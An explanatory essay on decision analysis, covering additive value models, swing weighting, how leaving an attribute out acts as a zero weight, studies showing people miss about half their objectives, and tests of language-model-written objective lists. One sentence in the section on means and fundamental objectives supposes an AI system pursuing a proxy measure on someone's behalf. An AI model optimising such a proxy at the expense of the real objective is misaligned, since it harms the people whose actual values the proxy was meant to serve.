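# How decision analysts choose which values to leave out of a model, and what this implies for AI objectives

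## What a decision model contains and how a value can be missing from it

Decision analysis is a set of methods for helping people choose between courses of action when they have several aims and cannot fully achieve them all. Ronald Howard coined the name in 1966, and ten years later Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published what *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual of 2009, calls the first complete account of the methods for several objectives. An analyst works for a client, who may be a public agency, a company or one person, and the values in the model are supposed to be the client's. The analyst helps the client list what matters, measure it and weigh it, and then works out which course of action those judgements favour.

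Decision analysts have had many kinds of clients. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed uses that ranged from siting airports and power plants to managing the blood bank of a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. At the hospital, he questioned the nurse who ordered the blood about two things she wanted to avoid, running short and letting blood pass its legal limit of twenty-one days. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, described a study in which two Californian coastal commissioners, several conservationists and a property developer rated the same invented building proposals. Public decisions usually involve more people than the client. A stakeholder is anyone affected by a decision or with a recognised interest in it. Under the British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria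 Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), however, the analyst formally draws out the preferences of only a chosen few, the "decision stakeholders", and everyone else can affect the result only through them.

### The parts of a model

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, works through the choice of a house, which illustrates the basic terms. The buyer is looking at five houses, and each is an *option* (many writers say "alternative"). She wants a low price, a home near the city centre, some character and enough space. Each of these is an *objective*, something a person or group wants to achieve through a decision. An *attribute* measures how far an option achieves an objective. Here the attributes are pounds for price, a city zone from A (central) to C (outlying) for closeness, yes or no for character, and square feet for size. The *range* of an attribute is the difference between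 its worst and best levels among the options. The worst price is £220,000 and the best is £120,000, so the range of price is £100,000.

A list is enough for four objectives. For more than about seven, the Government Analysis Function suggests an *objectives hierarchy*, a tree that divides broad objectives into more specific ones and has attributes only at its lowest level. A buyer with more objectives might divide "a good location" into closeness to the centre, quiet streets and nearby shops, and find a measure for each.

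Pounds and square feet do not add up, so the buyer turns each level into a score. The worst level of an attribute scores 0 and the best 100, and the scores in between reflect how strongly she feels about the steps. Morton gives Zone B a score of 70, which means that a move from Zone C to Zone B is worth 70 per cent of a move from Zone C to Zone A. She then gives each attribute a weight and adds up:

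$$V(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i\big(x_i(a)\big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here *a* is an option, *n* is the number of attributes, and *x<sub>i</sub>(a)* is the level of option *a* on attribute *i*, such as £180,000. The function *v<sub>i</sub>* turns that level into a score from 0 to 100, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the attribute's weight, and *V(a)* is the option's overall value. This is the additive value model, the standard form in the field.

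Morton's weights are 1.00 for price, 0.85 for closeness, 0.50 for size and 0.30 for character. Dividing each by their total gives 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11. The table shows each house's levels, with the scores in brackets, and its overall value from the formula, first with all four attributes and then without closeness.

| House | Price | Closeness | Character | Size (sq ft) | Value, all four | Value without closeness |
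|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £220,000 (0) | Zone A (100) | Yes (100) | 600 (67) | 56 | 35 |
| 2 | £180,000 (50) | Zone B (70) | Yes (100) | 600 (67) | **65** | 63 |
| 3 | £130,000 (95) | Zone C (0) | No (0) | 700 (100) | 55 | **81** |
| 4 | £120,000 (100) | Zone C (0) | No (0) | 500 (0) | 38 | 56 |
| 5 | £180,000 (50) | Zone B (70) | No (0) | 600 (67) | 54 | 46 |

Adding up the scores is legitimate only under a condition called preferential independence. How the buyer trades one attribute against another must not depend on the level of a third, and she must be able to score each attribute without looking at the rest. Morton describes a buyer who doesn't meet this condition. She values extra space in a cheap house because she would have money left for parties, but in an expensive house extra space is only more to clean, so no fixed number of points for space can be right. Edwards held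 that quite large departures from independence make little difference to the final ranking, at least where more of each attribute is always better or always worse. His claim is about how the terms combine and does not cover cases where a term is missing.

### What a weight measures

A *weight* is the value of moving one attribute from the worst to the best end of its range, relative to the other attributes. To find the weights, Morton uses a method called swing weighting. He asks the buyer to imagine that she owns a house with the worst level of every attribute (£220,000, Zone C, no character, 500 square feet). He then asks which attribute she would first improve to its best level, which she would improve next, and how much the second improvement is worth as a fraction of the first.

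A weight therefore doesn't measure how important something is in general. If all five houses cost between £178,000 and £180,000, the buyer could still believe that money matters more than anything else, but price should get almost no weight, because the choice between these houses hardly affects what she pays. For the same reason, Morton calls the question of whether saving money or saving lives is more important ill-formed. Nobody can answer it without knowing how much money and how many lives are at stake. *Multi-criteria analysis* points out that safety can properly carry less weight than maintenance costs when the options are about equally safe but differ widely in upkeep.

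*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows what happens when a buyer sets a weight without considering the range of prices. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer, asked how important price is, gives it a weight of 0.7. If the model keeps that weight and stretches the $200 difference over a full scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points to the runner-up's 4.1, although it is the worst or equal worst on fuel economy, performance and style. If the weights instead shrink in proportion to the ranges, the weight on price drops to 0.18 and the most expensive car, which is best on everything else, wins by a wide margin.

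People seem to be poor at making this adjustment unaided. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports experiments in which directly stated importance weights did not respond to the range. Monat collects results on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment). Fischer's subjects reached 0.12 when they stated importance and 0.62 when they used swing weights, and the average in a study by von Nitzsch and Weber was 0.34.

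Sources disagree about what to do about this. The Government Analysis Function calls weights based on perceived importance invalid and prescribes swing weighting. Monat would let people state importance, which comes naturally to them, and set the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels they can imagine, regardless of the options. But Monat's weights would still depend on a range, even though the buyer imagines it instead of taking it from the options, and someone still has to say which price deserves a 0 and which a 10. With either method, a weight means nothing apart from its scale. This matters for omissions because a client who strikes the "less important" objectives off a list is probably thinking of importance in general, when what counts is how much these particular options differ.

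### Leaving an attribute out

Suppose the buyer never writes closeness down. Her sum now has three terms, and if the other weights keep their proportions, each of them grows a little so that the total is 1 again. For an omitted attribute *j*, the new value of each house is

$$V_{-j}(a) = \frac{V(a) - w_j \, v_j\big(x_j(a)\big)}{1 - w_j}$$

If she had kept closeness on the list with a weight of zero and rescaled the other weights, she would have gotten the same numbers. Without the rescaling, every value would be smaller by the same factor, and the houses would rank in the same order. So leaving an attribute out has the same effect on the ranking as giving it a weight of zero.

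In the table, the omission moves House 3, which is cheap, roomy and in the outermost zone, into first place ahead of House 2. The buyer's calculation is the same as if she had decided that living near the centre was worth nothing to her, although she never decided that.

An attribute's weight is a poor guide to how much dropping it affects the ranking. Character has the smallest weight of the four, yet dropping it also puts House 3 in front, by 62 points to 61. Size has a larger weight, but dropping it leaves House 2 in front. House 2 leads House 3 by 10.6 points in the full model, and character alone contributes 11.3 points to that lead, while size favours House 3. The effect of dropping an attribute depends on its weight multiplied by the difference in scores between the leading options. An attribute on which every option scores the same adds the same amount to each, so dropping it does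 not change the ranking. For this reason, Morton would leave climate change out of a choice between software designs that do not affect it. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts this reason for dropping an attribute but urges care, since an option added later may score differently on it.

Giving an attribute a weight of zero produces the same ranking as leaving it out of the model, but readers can see the zero weight. They can object to it or increase it in a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether changing an input, such as a weight, changes the ranking. If the attribute is left out, the model has no weight for them to question or change.

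### How a value goes missing

Morton requires, among other things, that a good set of criteria capture everything the decision makers and stakeholders care about, and that it be small. These two requirements conflict in any important decision, so some value will nearly always be missing. How it came to be missing largely determines whether anyone can find it again.

*Multi-criteria analysis* describes a fictional family, the Joneses, buying a toaster. The example is meant to teach the method, but it also contains nearly every kind of omission. The old toaster browns unevenly, and the youngest daughter has burned her finger on its side. Fred Jones buys a new one with two criteria in mind, even toasting and the risk of burns. His wife then mentions that a friend's toaster has a rack for warming rolls, which nobody had thought of, and Fred returns his purchase.

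A model contains no record of a value that nobody thought of. Such omissions are probably common, since Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite evidence that firms often consider too few criteria when they evaluate strategic options. The results can hint at an omission when one option is at least as good as all the others on every criterion and better on some. In that case, the manual advises the team to ask whether a losing option has an advantage that no criterion represents. The list of participants can also help to show whose concerns nobody asked about.

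The Joneses next consult a consumer magazine, whose review covers several more features and eight possible drawbacks. They find this too much for a toaster and cut the criteria to six: price, a reheat setting, a warming rack, adjustable slots, evenness and the number of drawbacks. The six do not include protection from burned fingers, which the family had just agreed was essential.

Here the value was listed and then dropped. Edwards explicitly recommended such cuts, including "simply omitting the less important goals", and hoped that the list would not be complete. When a client spreads 100 points over many attributes, the minor ones either get a trivial share or take points from the major ones, so he considered eight attributes plenty and fifteen too many. A dropped objective is easy to trace if someone keeps the longer list. A reader who has both of the Joneses' lists can see that burns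 were dropped, but cannot see why unless someone also wrote down the reason.

The risk of burns may still be included among the drawbacks. The family first planned to count these, then noticed that some matter more than others, and gave each toaster one score for their overall seriousness. The toaster with the highest total, 70 out of 100, has five drawbacks, more than any other on the shortlist, and scores 0 on this criterion, which carries only 10 of the 100 points of weight. If hot sides are among the five, the Joneses' model gives the highest total to a toaster with the fault that led them to shop for one, and their table of scores would not show this.

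Merging of this kind leaves a label in the model without a record of what it covers. Edwards gives a more serious example. Coastal developments that serve more people also bring more traffic, and where the two rise together he suggests a single attribute, the number of people served, that takes the effects on traffic into account. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting. But unless the definition stays with the label, a later reader who sees "people served" cannot tell that it includes congestion, or how heavily congestion counts.

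A *proxy attribute*, an indirect measure used in place of the objective itself, has a similar effect. For example, a car buyer who cares about avoiding injuries might count safety features instead, because they are easy to count. The model includes the measure, but its link to the objective may be an unwritten assumption. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) cites an experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to emissions, the proxy, compared with illness, which the controls were meant to prevent.

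The family treated evenness, the other complaint about the old toaster, differently. They first rejected every model below the top two ratings for evenness, so it acted as a fixed constraint before it acted as a criterion. Evenness then received only 15 points, to Fred's discomfort, because the remaining models differed little in it. When a value appears in a model only as a constraint, falling short of the limit rules an option out whatever its other merits, and doing better than the limit earns nothing. The limit is usually on record, since someone has to apply it, but the options it removed and how narrowly they failed are easier to lose. The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to set such limits more tightly than they need to.

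Analysts can be just as open when they treat a value as outside the decision's scope. The same British guidance leaves cost out of the weighted criteria but gives it a separate branch of the hierarchy and a separate analysis, so it is hard to overlook. If the team agrees on the scope in conversation and doesn't record it, however, a reader of the model can't tell whether the team excluded a value or never thought of it.

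Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. Leaving an attribute out of a model sets this trade-off without anyone stating it, because any loss on that attribute, however large, then needs no compensation. Often this is harmless, because the options hardly differ on the attribute or the leading option would win anyway. A model need not be complete to be what the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips calls *requisite*, meaning sufficient to resolve the problem at hand. But in other cases the client would refuse the trade-off if it were spelled out. It is difficult for a house-buyer, a government department or someone specifying an AI system's goal to tell in time whether an omission is a sound simplification or a hidden trade-off.

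## Finding objectives that nobody has listed

Someone had to ask the house-buyer a question to remind her of closeness, because her own calculations could not reveal that she had left it out. Decision analysts have developed a fairly standard sequence of such questions. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) sets out most of it as advice to individuals, groups and public agencies.

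1. Each person writes down, alone, everything she hopes to achieve through the decision.
2. The analyst tells her that first lists usually miss half or more of what matters to the person who wrote them, and asks her to roughly double hers.
3. The analyst offers categories, such as short-term and long-term or personal and professional, and then goes through the people whom the decision will affect, asking what she wants for each of them.
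4. If there are already options on the table, she says what is good and bad about each. A buyer who feels uneasy about House 3, in spite of its price and size, may find that the reason is the long journey into town.
5. In a group, members read out one objective each in turn. The combined list keeps everything except duplicates, plus whatever the discussion adds. A public agency does the same with its stakeholders' lists, and sends each stakeholder the result with a note of where their own objectives went.
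6. Last, each person goes through a *master list*, a prepared list of objectives that people facing this kind of decision might have, and ticks the ones that apply to her.

At any point the analyst can also ask why an objective matters, which often reveals a more basic one. Discussion and master lists come late because other people's ideas tend to displace one's own.

Asking about the people affected can change what a decision seems to be about. Keeney's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) gives the example of air pollution standards. People who draft these standards have usually thought in parts per million of each pollutant, but stakeholders asked about their values would also mention health and visibility.

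Options are useful prompts for finding objectives but probably a poor starting point. According to Bond and colleagues' summary, León (1999), in *Value-Focused Thinking Versus Alternative-Focused Thinking*, found that people who began with their values formed a more inclusive picture of the decision than people who began with the options. This makes sense, since a buyer who looks at five houses without gardens may never write down "garden". Selart and Johansen (2011), in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, found that employees who began with values produced fewer ideas. That counts against Keeney's claim that starting from values is a good way to generate many options, but it doesn't conflict with León's result, which was about objectives.

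### How much people leave off their own lists

Two years before they published this advice, Bond and colleagues measured how incomplete a first list is, in *Generating Objectives* (2008). They ran three similar studies with business students. Each participant wrote down every relevant objective she could think of for a decision she knew well. She then ticked all the objectives that mattered to her on a master list of about thirty, and matched her own entries against the ticked ones. The researchers counted a ticked objective as *self-generated* if it matched something she had written, and as *recognised* if she agreed that it mattered but had not thought of it. One broad entry could match several items on the master list, so a participant who wrote in general terms could still get credit for the details.

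| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choosing a business school (already made) | Choosing a business school (already made) | Choosing a summer internship (under way) |
| Participants | 84 full-time MBA students | 102 executive MBA students | 33 first-year MBA students |
| Usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Self-generated objectives (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
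| Recognised objectives (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

So in each study the average participant had missed slightly more than half of what she later said was relevant.

Many of the missed objectives were important. In the first study, the average participant had missed four of their top ten objectives, 10 per cent had missed the one they ranked first, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. But those participants ranked the objectives straight after the matching, and might have favoured the ones they had thought of themselves. So in the second study the researchers asked for the ranking by e-mail a week later, when participants would be less likely to remember which objectives were theirs. This time 35 per cent had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

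The third study gave students who were choosing an internship ample opportunity to list their objectives. They had a week to think, received a reminder partway through and could consult others. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their recognised objectives at 6.8 and their self-generated ones at 7.4. The researchers also included a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, which averaged only 2.9, so participants were not simply rating everything highly.

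Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the participants who wrote the least should have recognised the most, but in the first study the correlation between the two counts was slightly positive (0.18, not statistically significant). Participants were also generous when they matched their entries. One of them matched a wish for multicultural colleagues with a chance to meet senior managers. Such matches hide omissions, so the true number may be higher.

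I̶t is harder to know what to make of "half".

The experimenters wrote the master lists, and a list with finer divisions will turn up more omissions. The internship list, for example, had separate items for a better résumé, useful contacts, prestige and job offers, which could all have been covered by "good for my career". Matching one entry to several items reduces the problem, but only if the participant notices that they belong together. The figure therefore depends partly on how finely the experimenters divided the lists, though this doesn't easily explain why so many people missed something in their own top five.

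The studies also examined only the objectives people listed, not the decisions they went on to make. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these omissions lead to worse decisions. Judit Lienert, a Swiss decision analyst, pointed to a broader gap in a 2019 interview with her institute, Eawag, saying that nobody had yet documented whether multi-criteria methods improve real, complex decisions.

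### What pooling adds

Bond and colleagues also describe a case where the people making the lists had strong reasons to be thorough. Seagate Technology, in 1993 the world's largest maker of disc drives, had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company, Seagate Software. In 1995 Keeney began interviewing twelve of its executives for about an hour each. He let them talk about their hopes and plans, then asked about groups they had barely mentioned, such as customers and shareholders. He then sent each executive a written list to correct.

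Together the twelve executives produced 39 specific objectives in eight categories, and the group agreed that the combined list was what the company wanted. On average, each had named 14 of the 39, or 36 per cent. The longest individual list had 23 and the shortest 8, and no objective came up in more than nine of the twelve interviews. The comparison is less exact than in the student studies, because the executives approved the list collectively instead of ticking each item individually. Some may have accepted objectives that they would not have considered their own.

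Bond and colleagues print the number of executives who named each objective, so one can work out how far a smaller group would have got. If *m* of the twelve named an objective, the chance that a random group of *k* executives would have missed it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = \binom{12-m}{k} \bigg/ \binom{12}{k}$$

On average, three executives together would have produced 28 of the 39 objectives, five would have produced 34, and nine would have produced 38.

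Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, found much the same with 71 stakeholders in five Swiss decisions about regional wastewater systems. A participant with no prompts named only 3.3 objectives on average. With the help of an online survey, the participants in each case together arrived at between 30 and 38, and five to nine people were enough to reach that total. (This is far more than a model can comfortably weigh, and public-policy hierarchies already tend to grow too large.)

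These numbers are encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but they measure only how quickly a group runs out of objectives that its own members can think of or recognise. The 39 objectives at Seagate are the ones that at least one of the twelve executives mentioned, so the calculation would put their list at 100 per cent even if all twelve had overlooked something.

### Too narrow or too shallow

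Bond and colleagues (2010) distinguish two ways people miss objectives. They may think too narrowly, considering only one or two kinds of objective, such as career benefits, or too shallowly, stopping early even within the kinds they do consider. Prompting people with categories ought to help with narrow thinking, and pushing them to keep going ought to help with shallow thinking.

The researchers began by asking 94 students to list their objectives for buying a poster. They then showed the students 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed the ones they now ticked. Of the 78 usable answers, 49 per cent described narrow thinking and 36 per cent described shallow thinking.

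The researchers then sorted each master list from their 2008 data into four categories. In the first study they reanalyzed, participants had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. The researchers calculated that the averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference, and took the larger observed gap as strong evidence of narrow thinking.

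That inference looks mistaken. They identified each participant's best and worst categories from the counts themselves, and the best of four categories will beat the average by luck alone. Suppose someone ticks 14 objectives, in categories of three, three, four and four, and she had thought of six of them at random. On average, her fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six and her emptiest about 0.6, very close to what the participants produced. So the evidence for narrow thinking has to come from what the students said about themselves and from whether category prompts work.

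Three experiments tested the prompts. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added another 4.5, which they rated almost as important as the originals. Either the headings or the second chance to think could have produced the gain.

In the second experiment, 158 new MBA students gave usable answers. Each made one list of objectives for choosing a school, with no second chance. Some had only blank lines, some had blank lines under five headings, and some had four sample objectives at the top. The headings raised the average number of entries from 9.2 to 12.7. Yet the students with headings recognised an average of 7.9 missed objectives on the master list, the same number as the students with only blank lines. They had written more specific objectives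 but had not covered a wider range.

The samples seem to have done harm, because students who saw them recognised on average 10.8 objectives they had missed. Bond and colleagues link this to the known finding in memory research that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. The choice of samples may have made it worse, since three of the four were school reputation, school ranking and faculty reputation.

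In the third experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, an average of 6.4 each, and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the six began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on their first attempt, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added (average) | Students who added at least one |
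|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning accounted for most of the difference. Most students who were only politely asked to check their work concluded that it was complete. Students with a higher target added more objectives, though those who had to find nine found only about five. On average, the added objectives were about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9). Using headings as well as the warning added another 0.8 of an objective, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

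On this evidence, shallow thinking looks like the larger problem, despite what the students said about their posters. However, the table counts added entries, and the second experiment showed that adding entries does not necessarily reduce the number of gaps. Even after the successful prompts, students found many relevant objectives on the master list that they had missed.

The Swiss stakeholders responded in a similar way. Haag and colleagues found that neither category prompts nor a task in which participants took another perspective substantially increased the number or breadth of objectives. With a master list, participants arrived at 12 objectives in 5.3 categories, compared with 3.3 objectives in 2.9 categories from simple brainstorming. Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, so participants may have ticked some that mattered little to them. But a master list needs no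 facilitator, and it uncovered more objectives than any other aid in these studies.

### Master lists written by language models

Bond and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that most personal decisions have no master list. A language model can now write one for almost any decision in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert tested how good such lists are. They took six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which experienced analysts had worked out the objectives for an organisational or policy decision. The papers covered the evacuation of large buildings, the appraisal of junior soldiers, energy for the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity, automated driving and early drug development.

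For each subject, Simon and Siebert gave the model a short request and, separately, a long one. In the long request, they explained nine properties of a good set of objectives and told the model to leave out means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. Simon and Siebert scored the twelve lists on each property from 1 to 7, and at least one author from each original paper checked the scores.

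Most of the objectives were fine individually, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists as a whole did badly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding duplication and 2 for conciseness. Eleven of the twelve lists had twenty entries. The evacuation lists left out risks to rescuers and effects on friends and relatives, and the driving lists left out speed and comfort. The drug-development lists left out economic cost to society but included several overlapping entries about return on investment. One driving list included response time, which matters mainly because it affects safety, so a model that scored both response time and safety would count some of the same benefit twice.

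Defence energy was the exception, with completeness scores of 6 and 5.5. Simon and Siebert suggest this was because the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents, which the language model had probably also seen.

The long request helped very little. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. For cybersecurity and drug development, Simon and Siebert then added Keeney's suggestions for drawing out objectives, such as imagining an ideal option, and gave the model an expert critique of its first attempt. With both aids, the lists shrank to six objectives and lost most of their duplication, raising the scores for that criterion from 2 to 5 for cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 for drug development. Most of the gaps remained, with completeness rising from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and falling from 5 to 4.5 for drug development.

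The benchmark is somewhat suspect, because Simon co-wrote the defence paper and Siebert the drug-development paper. But the lists on those two subjects scored highest for completeness, so Simon and Siebert don't seem to have marked them down for differing from their own. The study also has no lists from ordinary people for comparison, which is a larger weakness. Keeney looked at the two evacuation lists and thought them "better than most individuals could create", though he would not have used either in a formal analysis.

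The models are also old. All the scored lists came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, instead names GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2. Simon and Siebert ran some of the requests on the other models as a check and saw the same broad pattern, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists.

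Nobody seems to have repeated the scoring with the models of late 2026. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) compares model-written criteria with those of human annotators, but it too relies on older models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5. In each of 75 cases, another language model judged which of several prompting methods came closest to the annotators' criteria. Dividing the work among several copies of Qwen2.5 was judged closest in 38 of them. Even the closest method can leave out a great deal, and the annotators' own criteria may well have had the kind of gaps that Bond and colleagues found. Current models would probably be better at following an instruction to leave out means objectives, which GPT-4o mini mostly did not follow. It is less clear whether they would also fill the gaps, particularly where nobody has published the missing concerns.

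*CritLens* (2026) criticises research on automated decision models for assuming that the output is good enough to use directly. Simon and Siebert recommend a more cautious routine, in which people list their own objectives before they see the model's, so that the model's list does not anchor them. People then merge the two lists, let the model improve the wording of individual objectives, remove overlaps themselves and check the whole set against the decision.

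Their worked example, on defence energy, also shows how a routine like this can lose objectives. Merging nine objectives from people with twelve from the model left nine, and the final list had six. Domestic jobs, political friction and the health effects of energy use each appeared on only one of the original lists, and the merger dropped all three. The rule was to keep objectives that were essential and not redundant, but Simon and Siebert do not say which test each of the three failed.

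### People whom nobody asked

A master list can remind people only of what its writers thought of. For their first study in 2008, Bond and colleagues drew up 28 objectives for choosing a business school, after brainstorming and talking to former students. They also left space for participants to add their own. Several participants wrote in the same missing items, and the researchers added three of them to the next version: diversity, alumni support and the school's ranking. Without that space, the researchers might not have noticed that they had left out even something as obvious as rankings.

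Blank lines for extra objectives help only the people who receive the form. UNITRACC's *App helps with difficult decisions* describes a study of future wastewater treatment in the Paris region. Lienert's group first held a workshop where local experts set the environmental and socio-economic objectives, then based a survey of 655 residents on it. In such a design, residents can influence how much each objective counts, but an objective that the experts missed stays missing unless the survey invites additions. *LAMDA* (2026), a system that uses language models to turn text into a diagram of a decision, has a similar limit. Its developers applied it to discussions among disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. The concerns of patients or shopkeepers who take no part in such a discussion get into the diagram only if an expert mentions them.

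Asking insiders to think about outsiders is a weak substitute for asking the outsiders themselves. At Seagate, Keeney's questions covered what the company should do for society, but eleven of the twelve executives named nothing in that category. Only half named anything under customer value. The perspective-taking task also did little to help the Swiss stakeholders.

Insiders' lists will probably be most thorough about what the insiders pay for or are responsible for, and least thorough about burdens on other people. The gaps at Seagate fit this pattern, as do the model-written lists, which left out rescuers, relatives and costs to society. But the pattern comes from a handful of cases, and the driving lists do not fit it, because they left out the passengers' own comfort.

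Analysts can make such gaps less likely by choosing participants deliberately. Eawag recommends a stakeholder analysis, a systematic survey of who has an interest in the decision, which may include the presumed interests of future generations. Somebody has to speak for those generations, and the analyst should record who did. Judging by the numbers from Seagate and Switzerland, five to nine similar people may come up with nearly everything that their group will think of. An analyst with twenty interviews should therefore hold a few in each of several groups, starting with the people who had no part in writing the master list.

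## Arranging the objectives, choosing measures and checking that the set is complete

A pooled list of thirty or forty objectives mixes broad aims with narrow ones, and things people want for their own sake with things that only help to bring them about. Analysts sort the list into an objectives hierarchy before using it in a model. Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, described a way of doing this, with examples from transport and medical treatment. Analysts mainly use two questions. They ask "Why does this matter?" to move up from a means to the end it serves, and "What does this consist of?" to move down from a broad objective to its parts.

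### Asking why and asking what

*Multi-criteria analysis* applies the first question to car safety. Suppose a buyer lists "passive safety features", such as side bars and a rigid body cage. When the analyst asks why she cares about them, she says they could reduce injuries in a crash. She also lists "active safety", because it would make a crash less likely. If the analyst then asks why she wants fewer crashes and milder injuries, she says she doesn't want to be hurt or killed, and she has no further reason to give.

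Avoiding injury and avoiding death are her *fundamental objectives*, the ones she values for their own sake in the decision at hand. Side bars are a *means objective*. The qualifier "in the decision at hand" is needed because the questions could go on. She presumably wants to survive so that she can enjoy her life, but every decision she makes would lead to that answer, and nobody could tell her how much each car contributes to it. It is sensible to stop at the last answer that the choice of car can noticeably affect.

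The parts of the objective "fewer injuries" are fewer injuries to the driver, to passengers, to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Each reduction is worth having even if injuries to the other groups stay the same. The manual suggests splitting safety into passive and active safety, but these are two ways of preventing injuries. An analyst who divides safety this way may never ask whose injuries count.

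Scoring both side bars and injuries would count some of the same benefit twice, as would scoring both response time and safety in the list for automated driving. Scoring only the side bars would give a car credit for having them even if they don't work. This mistake becomes more dangerous when an AI system pursues the means on someone's behalf.

An analyst can also easily delete a means objective too soon. The house-buyer might say she wants to be near the centre because it shortens her journey to work, and the analyst might then replace closeness with minutes of commuting. But she may also like to walk home from the theatre, and the model would now omit that reason. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, describe networks in which arrows run from means to ends. An objective in such a network can lead to several others, whereas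 in a tree it sits under only one. Before deleting a means, the analyst should follow every arrow from it and check that the end is in the model.

Asking why an objective matters can improve its measure even when the objective stays where it is. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) describes his work for Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms. In 1972 a planning committee there started from the company's stated purpose of helping employees achieve their personal, professional and financial goals, and worked down to twelve attributes. One of these measured coverage outside the United States by the share of promising foreign centres that the firm covered adequately. Two years later the committee considered why it wanted to expand abroad. The main reasons were to soften the effects of an American recession and to take up opportunities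 overseas. The committee switched to measuring foreign business as a percentage of American business, which was easier to calculate and showed more directly how exposed the firm was to a recession at home.

### Starting from the top or from the options

The Woodward-Clyde committee worked top-down, from an overall purpose to its parts. An analyst who works bottom-up starts with the options, identifies the differences between them that matter, and groups those differences under headings.

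Franco and Montibeller compare the two approaches using the example of a client who had to choose a site for an industrial plant in Brazil. Working top-down, the analyst divides "best plant location" into logistics costs and the benefits of the site, then divides the benefits into efficient maintenance, planning permission, access to logistics services and a supply of skilled labour. Working bottom-up, the analyst would look for whatever distinguishes one site from another and build the same kind of tree from the lowest level up.

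Working bottom-up can miss what the options have in common, such as the lack of a garden at all five houses. Objectives set from above can fill such gaps. The British transport department's appraisal scheme of the 1990s, which the manual uses as an example, included access to everyday facilities, especially for people without a car. An analyst who started from three possible routes for a bypass might never list that objective. But she would notice at once that one route runs past a school, which someone working from a mission statement would probably miss.

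When an analyst works top-down, the resulting objectives depend on whose purpose heads the tree. The Brazilian tree has no entry for the people who live near the site. If the client means the best location for the company, breaking that goal into parts will not bring them in. The tree may also contain an overlap, since good access to logistics services presumably matters partly because it lowers logistics costs, which have their own branch.

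The same person may produce differently shaped trees by the two routes, and the shape alone can change the weights people assign, as Marttunen and colleagues explain in their review of biases. An analyst with enough time can try both routes and ask about every objective that appears in only one of the trees.

### Five properties of a good set

Keeney and Raiffa's book of 1976 gives five properties that a set of attributes should have:

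- *Complete*: together the attributes show how well an option does on everything important in the decision.
- *Operational*: people can find out or judge how each option performs, and can use the answer.
- *Decomposable*: the client can evaluate the options a piece at a time instead of having to consider everything at once.
- *Non-redundant*: no consequence counts twice.
- *Minimal*: the set is as small as the other requirements allow.

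Later authors use similar lists but disagree about what a complete set must cover. Franco and Montibeller require it to cover the organisation's essential objectives. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, require it to cover all the important consequences and the concerns of stakeholders. The Brazilian tree might well be complete by Franco and Montibeller's standard, but it would fail the wider one if the plant's neighbours had any objection to noise or smoke.

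Completeness also conflicts with minimality. The house-buyer had five options and four attributes, so she needed 20 levels and four weights. With Seagate's 39 objectives, she would need 195 levels and 39 weights, and most of the weights would be tiny. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives six to twenty as the typical number of criteria, but says that a decision such as where to store nuclear waste may need more than a hundred. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues warn that beyond some point extra detail draws attention away from the most relevant objectives.

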